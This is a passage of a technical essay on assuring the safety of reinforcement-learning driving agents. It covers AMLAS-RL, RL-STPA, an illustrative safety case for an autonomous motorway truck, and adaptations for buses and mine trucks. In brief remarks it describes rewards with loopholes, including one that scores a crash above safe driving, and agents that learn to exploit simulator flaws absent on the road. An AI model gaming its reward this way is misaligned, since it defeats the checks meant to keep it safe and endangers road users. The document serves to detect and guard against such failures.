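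| Deployment | They test the component in the vehicle and log its errors | The log also covers the sequence of states before each error |

The requirements change because the safety of an action usually depends on the situation. Holding speed for one second may be harmless 200 metres from a stopped car but fatal at 70 metres.

Data management changes most between AMLAS and AMLAS-RL. AMLAS has engineers check whether a dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and AMLAS-RL applies the same four checks to the simulator. The motorway simulator that Hoel and colleagues used falls short on three. It is less relevant because it gives the agent exact positions, which real sensors cannot provide, less accurate because braking takes effect at once, and incomplete because no car ever stands still. Its balance is better, because slow vehicles ahead and fast ones behind give the agent plenty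 of practice at overtaking. An engineer who compared the simulator with a description of a real motorway could have noticed before training began that it had no stationary cars.

The three plans replace the three parts of a dataset. Developers follow the training plan and check their agent against the internal test plan, but they do not see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the agent to pass it. Engineers design the reward after checking the data, even though the reward influences which situations the agent visits. Imrie and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Until it is solved, engineers would have to repeat the balance check after training.

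### A small vehicle with large tolerances

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out after 250 time steps, while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in zones that could damage the goods. Developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified probability model from 5,000 further trials and analysed it with a program called PRISM.

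| | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

In the targeted trials, the vehicle failed two of its three requirements near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage, so the vehicle never reached deployment.

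The passes are less convincing. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate is just under 58%, so the internal test does not establish the required 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be due to chance, since 144 successes is only six fewer than the 150 needed. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the table gives averages. If half the missions spent no steps in a zone and half spent 32, the average would be 16, but half the missions would exceed the limit.

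Some of the published formulas also need correcting. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative cost, so the vehicle gains ten points for hitting the obstacle. A property meant to require that the vehicle arrives in 60% of missions instead requires that it collides in 60% of them. The results suggest that the software did not contain these errors, but an assessor would have to check the code to be sure.

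The tolerances are suitable for demonstrating a method but far too loose for road use. A truck that collided at the maximum permitted rate and made ten trips a day would crash about once a day. Other worked examples are also small-scale. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* presents the SAFE-RL framework and demonstrates it in three reinforcement-learning applications in small autonomous vehicles.

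### Finding the hazards first

AMLAS assumes that somebody has already identified the hazards. One way to identify them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson. Analysts using STPA treat accidents as failures of control, not only of parts, and work out how each control action could cause harm. A neural network has no separate braking or steering logic for engineers to examine, so *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) divides the agent's task into phases and tests each one separately.

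For a motorway truck, the phases might be following another vehicle, changing lanes and dealing with an obstruction. The table applies the method's four kinds of unsafe action to braking.

| Unsafe action | Example for a truck |
|---|---|
| Missing | It holds its speed towards a stopped car |
| Not needed | It brakes hard on an empty road and a car hits it from behind |
| Too early or too late | It starts braking 70 metres from a stopped car |
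| Too weak or too short | It releases the brakes when a bend briefly hides the car |

Engineers then disturb the simulation to find out when these actions occur. Senczyszyn and colleagues did this by adding wind to a simulation of a drone flying round a tree. The drone succeeded in every flight in still air, 95% of flights at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. For a truck, engineers would instead weaken the brakes, delay the sensor data and vary the load in steps.

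Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, which seems too generous. The trials they describe in detail had 20 flights each, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the requirement allowed, although every flight was counted as a success. They also state that the method cannot guarantee finding every hazard.

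### An illustrative top claim

The argument below is an illustration, not a published safety case, and its limits are round numbers chosen to make the reasoning concrete. The truck combines Hoel and colleagues' ensemble agent with a vehicle control interface and a separate runtime safety check. Nobody is known to have built this combination.

The top claim is that *on a named stretch of three-lane motorway with separate carriageways, in dry weather and daylight, at up to 90 km/h and with any legal load, the truck has fewer than one police-reportable collision per million kilometres, regardless of fault*. This rate is close to the US average for human-driven trucks on all roads. Motorways are safer than average, so a real claim would probably need a stricter limit. The operational design domain must include stationary cars because they occur on motorways, whether or not the agent has trained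 with them.

| Sub-claim | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|
| The reward matches the requirements | No run that crashes within two minutes has a higher return than a collision-free run from the same start |
| The simulator is valid | In 59 matched stops for each load and gradient, the real truck never needs more road than the simulated one |
| The policy drives well | Without its protections, the agent covers 30,000 km of unseen simulated traffic with no collision |
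| The agent detects unfamiliar situations | The alarm comes in time to stop in 59 of 59 trials per hazard, with no false alarm in 300 hours of ordinary driving |
| The backup policy is safe | It causes no collision in 3,000 simulated activations with realistic drivers behind |
| The interface is sound | No injected fault, on any route to the actuators, produces a movement outside the permitted limits |
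| The runtime safety check works | A proof covers every permitted speed and load, and the complete truck hits nothing in 1,500 track encounters with a stopped vehicle |
| Monitoring catches problems | The operator stops the fleet if the check intervenes at least twice as often over 10,000 km as it did in testing |

A run of 59 successes shows, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 95%. The driving test is meant to show that the agent alone crashes less than once in 10,000 km. The other protections would then have to prevent 99% of those crashes to meet the top claim.

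### Reward, simulator and driving performance

The reward that Hoel and colleagues used fails that criterion. A truck stuck behind a vehicle at 15 m/s earns 0.6 points a second, which totals 60 points after discounting if it continues forever. A truck that overtakes, drives at top speed for two minutes and then crashes gets about 66, even after the penalties for the lane change and the collision. For that crash to score below a parked truck, the collision penalty would have to be about 230 points instead of 10, which might disrupt training. Nobody has published results for this agent with such a penalty.

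A corrected reward could still have loopholes. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK-based professional network, warns in its guidance SCSC-153B, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, that an agent may learn to exploit a simulator flaw that does not exist on the road. It suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, but notes that maintaining two is likely to be expensive. For a truck, the expense may be worthwhile, because an agent that relies on a flaw in one simulator should perform worse in the other, unless both share the flaw.

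The simulator would fail the stopping test at the first stop because it stops the truck from 25 m/s in 78 metres, while a real truck with the same deceleration and a half-second brake lag needs about 91. Engineers can add the lag but would still need track measurements for empty, part-loaded and full trucks. The simulated cars all follow one standard model, so engineers would also have to compare their gaps, speeds and lane changes with recordings from the chosen motorway. AMLAS-RL's example offers little help with these comparisons because its vehicle existed only in simulation, though Imrie and colleagues plan a physical demonstration.

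There is very little evidence of driving performance. The published test had 100 episodes of 100 seconds, which is at most 250 km of driving. Finishing them all without a collision shows only that the agent crashes less than once in about 83 km. Reaching 30,000 km would take 375 hours of simulated driving at 80 km/h, which is not much for a computer.

Driving a long test distance does not guarantee that the controller meets varied situations. In SCSC-153B, coverage for reinforcement learning means the number of state–action pairs that engineers have tried, with repeats where the outcome depends on chance. Engineers could sort motorway situations by the truck's lane, by five bands each for its speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle ahead, and by three conditions for the space on each side. That gives 3,375 situations and, with ten actions, 33,750 pairs. Trying each pair 59 times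 would take about two million decisions, or 553 hours. The main doubt is whether the categories are adequate, since they leave out events such as a motorcycle riding between lanes or a load falling from a lorry.

### Unfamiliar situations and the backup policy

The ensemble flagged a stopped car, a speeding car and oncoming traffic, but nobody measured its false alarms in ordinary driving.

A much simpler check might have caught two of the three. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes one that stores the lowest and highest value of each input in training and flags anything outside that range. The cars in training had speeds of 15 to 35 m/s, so the check would flag both the stationary car and the one at 55 m/s. It would need to use absolute speeds, because a car passing at 35 m/s while the truck moves at 5 m/s has the same relative speed as the speeding car. If any car had stopped in a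 queue during training, the range would include zero and the check would miss the stationary car.

The range check cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, but ten networks might, which could justify using them. Engineers should therefore include such combinations in the list of hazards and run both methods on them.

The criteria for the alarm and the backup policy have to be set together. At 80 km/h, a truck takes 12,500 hours to cover a million kilometres, so one false alarm per 100 hours causes 125 needless stops. If one stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, these stops use up an eighth of the total collision allowance. At 36 false alarms an hour, as in the earlier example of a 1% threshold, needless stops would cause about 450 collisions per million kilometres.

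Braking in lane worked for the stopped car, but the published tests don't measure what happens behind the truck. Under SCSC-153B, engineers must define a safe state for each place, because a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane may be in danger. A better backup would slow the truck and move it to the hard shoulder where there is one. That requires a lane change, possibly just after the agent has rejected every lane change as too uncertain, so engineers would need a conventional planner for it.

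### The interface and the runtime safety check

Evidence for the interface consists of designs, such as the one in *Managing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. There are no published fault-injection results for an interface connected to this agent. Fault-injection tests should run on the truck's own computer, because different numerical precision could change a coefficient of variation from 0.0201 to 0.0199, and a decision that the agent rejected in the laboratory would then pass the threshold of 0.02. These tests also cover only the faults that engineers think of.

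The runtime safety check has the strongest theoretical support, at least for stopping, but the lane-change filter of Pathare and colleagues has no proof. Engineers still need a measured lower limit on the truck's braking for every permitted load, brake temperature and gradient.

Hawkins and colleagues at York advise engineers to account for redundancy from conventional components when they allocate requirements to the learned component. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a safety switch, similar to the Simplex architecture, which may reduce the assurance that the learned component needs. Pairing a learned agent with a conventional component is probably the most practical way to use one in a heavy vehicle today, but it works only to the extent that the two fail independently.

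Suppose the truck meets a stopped vehicle in its lane every 20,000 km, or 50 times per million km. If collisions with stopped vehicles may use a tenth of the allowance, the truck can hit at most one in 500. It would just meet that limit if the agent's driving and alarm both failed in one encounter out of 20 and the check missed one in 25 of those failures.

Now suppose the sensors miss one stopped vehicle in 300. The agent and the check then both miss that vehicle, and the truck hits about one stopped vehicle in 190 overall. Better training would not bring the collision rate below one in 300. The track test therefore has to use the real sensors. At five minutes per run, 1,500 runs take 125 hours, which is feasible for a manufacturer. Giving the check a different type of sensor from the agent's would reduce the failures they share.

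### Monitoring after release

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from warning signs that appear before an accident. Interventions by the runtime safety check are a useful warning sign because they are far more common than collisions. Even a truck that crashed ten times as often as the top claim allows would drive 100,000 km, on average, before its first collision. But if testing led engineers to expect ten interventions in 10,000 km, and interventions occur independently, 20 or more would occur over that distance by chance only about 0.35% of the time.

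No fleet has published intervention counts for a learned agent of this kind. Such counts would also miss the most worrying cases, because a car that the sensors never reported triggers neither an alarm nor an intervention. Engineers could look for missed cars by comparing the truck's list of objects with stored camera and LiDAR data after each shift.

The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that an accident may leave the automated vehicle undamaged. For example, a truck might brake for no reason and cause two cars behind it to collide. A recorder that saves data only after an impact to the truck would keep nothing, so it should also save data from before and after every hard braking. Before release, engineers can check the recorder by treating problems found in testing as accidents and trying to reconstruct them from the stored data.

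### The same argument for a bus

For a bus, the top claim must also limit injuries that occur without a collision. Unnecessary braking becomes one of the main hazards, and the truck's criterion for false alarms is much too loose. At an average of 20 km/h, one false alarm per 100 hours means one every 2,000 km. That is 300 times the limit of one per 600,000 km from the Transport for London research on full-strength emergency braking. Demonstrating the stricter limit would take 1.8 million km, or 90,000 hours, without a false activation.

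Gentler braking is a more practical answer, but it lengthens the braking distance from 50 km/h from about 24 metres at 4 m/s² to 64 metres at 1.5 m/s², excluding any distance travelled before braking starts. The sensors would have to detect hazards earlier, or the bus would have to drive more slowly. The criterion for the backup policy should therefore limit both collisions and passenger falls, and engineers would need measurements of how standing passengers react to its braking.

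The motorway agent would also have to be replaced. It has never driven among pedestrians or cyclists or stopped at a bus stop, so its 250 km of test driving would not be evidence that it is safe on a city route. The interface tests could be reused if the hardware were the same, but their braking limits would have to change.

### The same argument for a mine haul truck

A mine operator can put site rules into the top claim, such as a speed limit on ramps and a ban on people walking in the autonomous area. The safety case then needs evidence that people follow these rules, for instance entry gate records. Stopping in the lane is usually a safer backup at a mine than on a motorway.

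Load needs far more attention. Holding a 404-tonne truck at 30 km/h on a 10% descent takes about 3.3 megawatts of continuous braking, ignoring rolling resistance. The same truck empty, at about 164 tonnes, needs 1.3 megawatts. If the brakes cannot sustain the loaded figure, the check has to reduce the speed before the descent begins. The agent should receive the load as an input, and the simulator has to match the real truck both loaded and empty, on wet and dry ramps. No published trial reports these measurements for a learned driving policy.

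Mine roads also move as digging advances. Each new ramp or junction changes the operational design domain, so the operator would need a rule for which changes require new simulations and which require only an updated map. A second mine could reuse the methods from the first mine's safety case, but it would need its own evidence on gradients, surfaces and traffic rules.

### What to repeat after retraining

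The illustrative truck stops learning before release. Bragg and Habli consider systems that keep adapting in service, which need the additional claim that every change is safe as it happens. With a fixed agent, engineers can test each new version while the old one drives. How much they must repeat depends on what they changed:

| Change | Repeat | Can stand if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
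| More training, same reward and simulator | Driving performance, alarm thresholds, backup activations, complete-truck track tests, expected intervention rate | Simulator measurements, interface fault tests, stopping proof |
| New reward | All of the above and the reward comparison | Simulator measurements, interface fault tests, stopping proof |
| New sensor | Alarm and perception tests, backup activations, complete-truck track tests | Brake measurements; the stopping proof, if range and delay are no worse |
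| New brakes or a heavier load | Simulator measurements, stopping proof, every test that depends on stopping distance | Interface tests that do not involve braking |

Even a small amount of extra training belongs in the first row, because it can change the agent's decisions in situations it was not meant to affect. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* that adding wind to the drone's training raised its success rate in wind from 55% to 95%. Engineers would still have to repeat the flights in still air and around other obstacles. They would also have to repeat a truck's tests after the extra training that *Uncertainty-Directed Training of a Reinforcement Learning Agent for Tactical Decision-Making* proposes.

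SCSC-153B recommends a fixed set of test situations, each with a minimum level of performance that every new version must meet. For the truck, the set should include every past collision, every confirmed missed alarm and the stopped car. This helps protect against new versions losing abilities in known situations. SCSC-153B considers abilities in rare situations harder to protect, and warns that confidence from testing earlier versions declines as new versions accumulate.

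Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unsafe agent passes verification. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, a team that submits ten has a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall chance near 5%, each version would need about 53,000 km without a collision instead of 30,000. The verification team should also replace any scenario whose details it has revealed to the developers, because they may train the next version on it.

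The truck should install a new version of the agent only when parked, confirm that the file is complete and authorised, and keep the previous version in case installation fails. But the previous version is not always safe to use. If engineers retrained the agent because it could hit stopped cars, a truck whose update fails should stay parked until someone installs the new version correctly.
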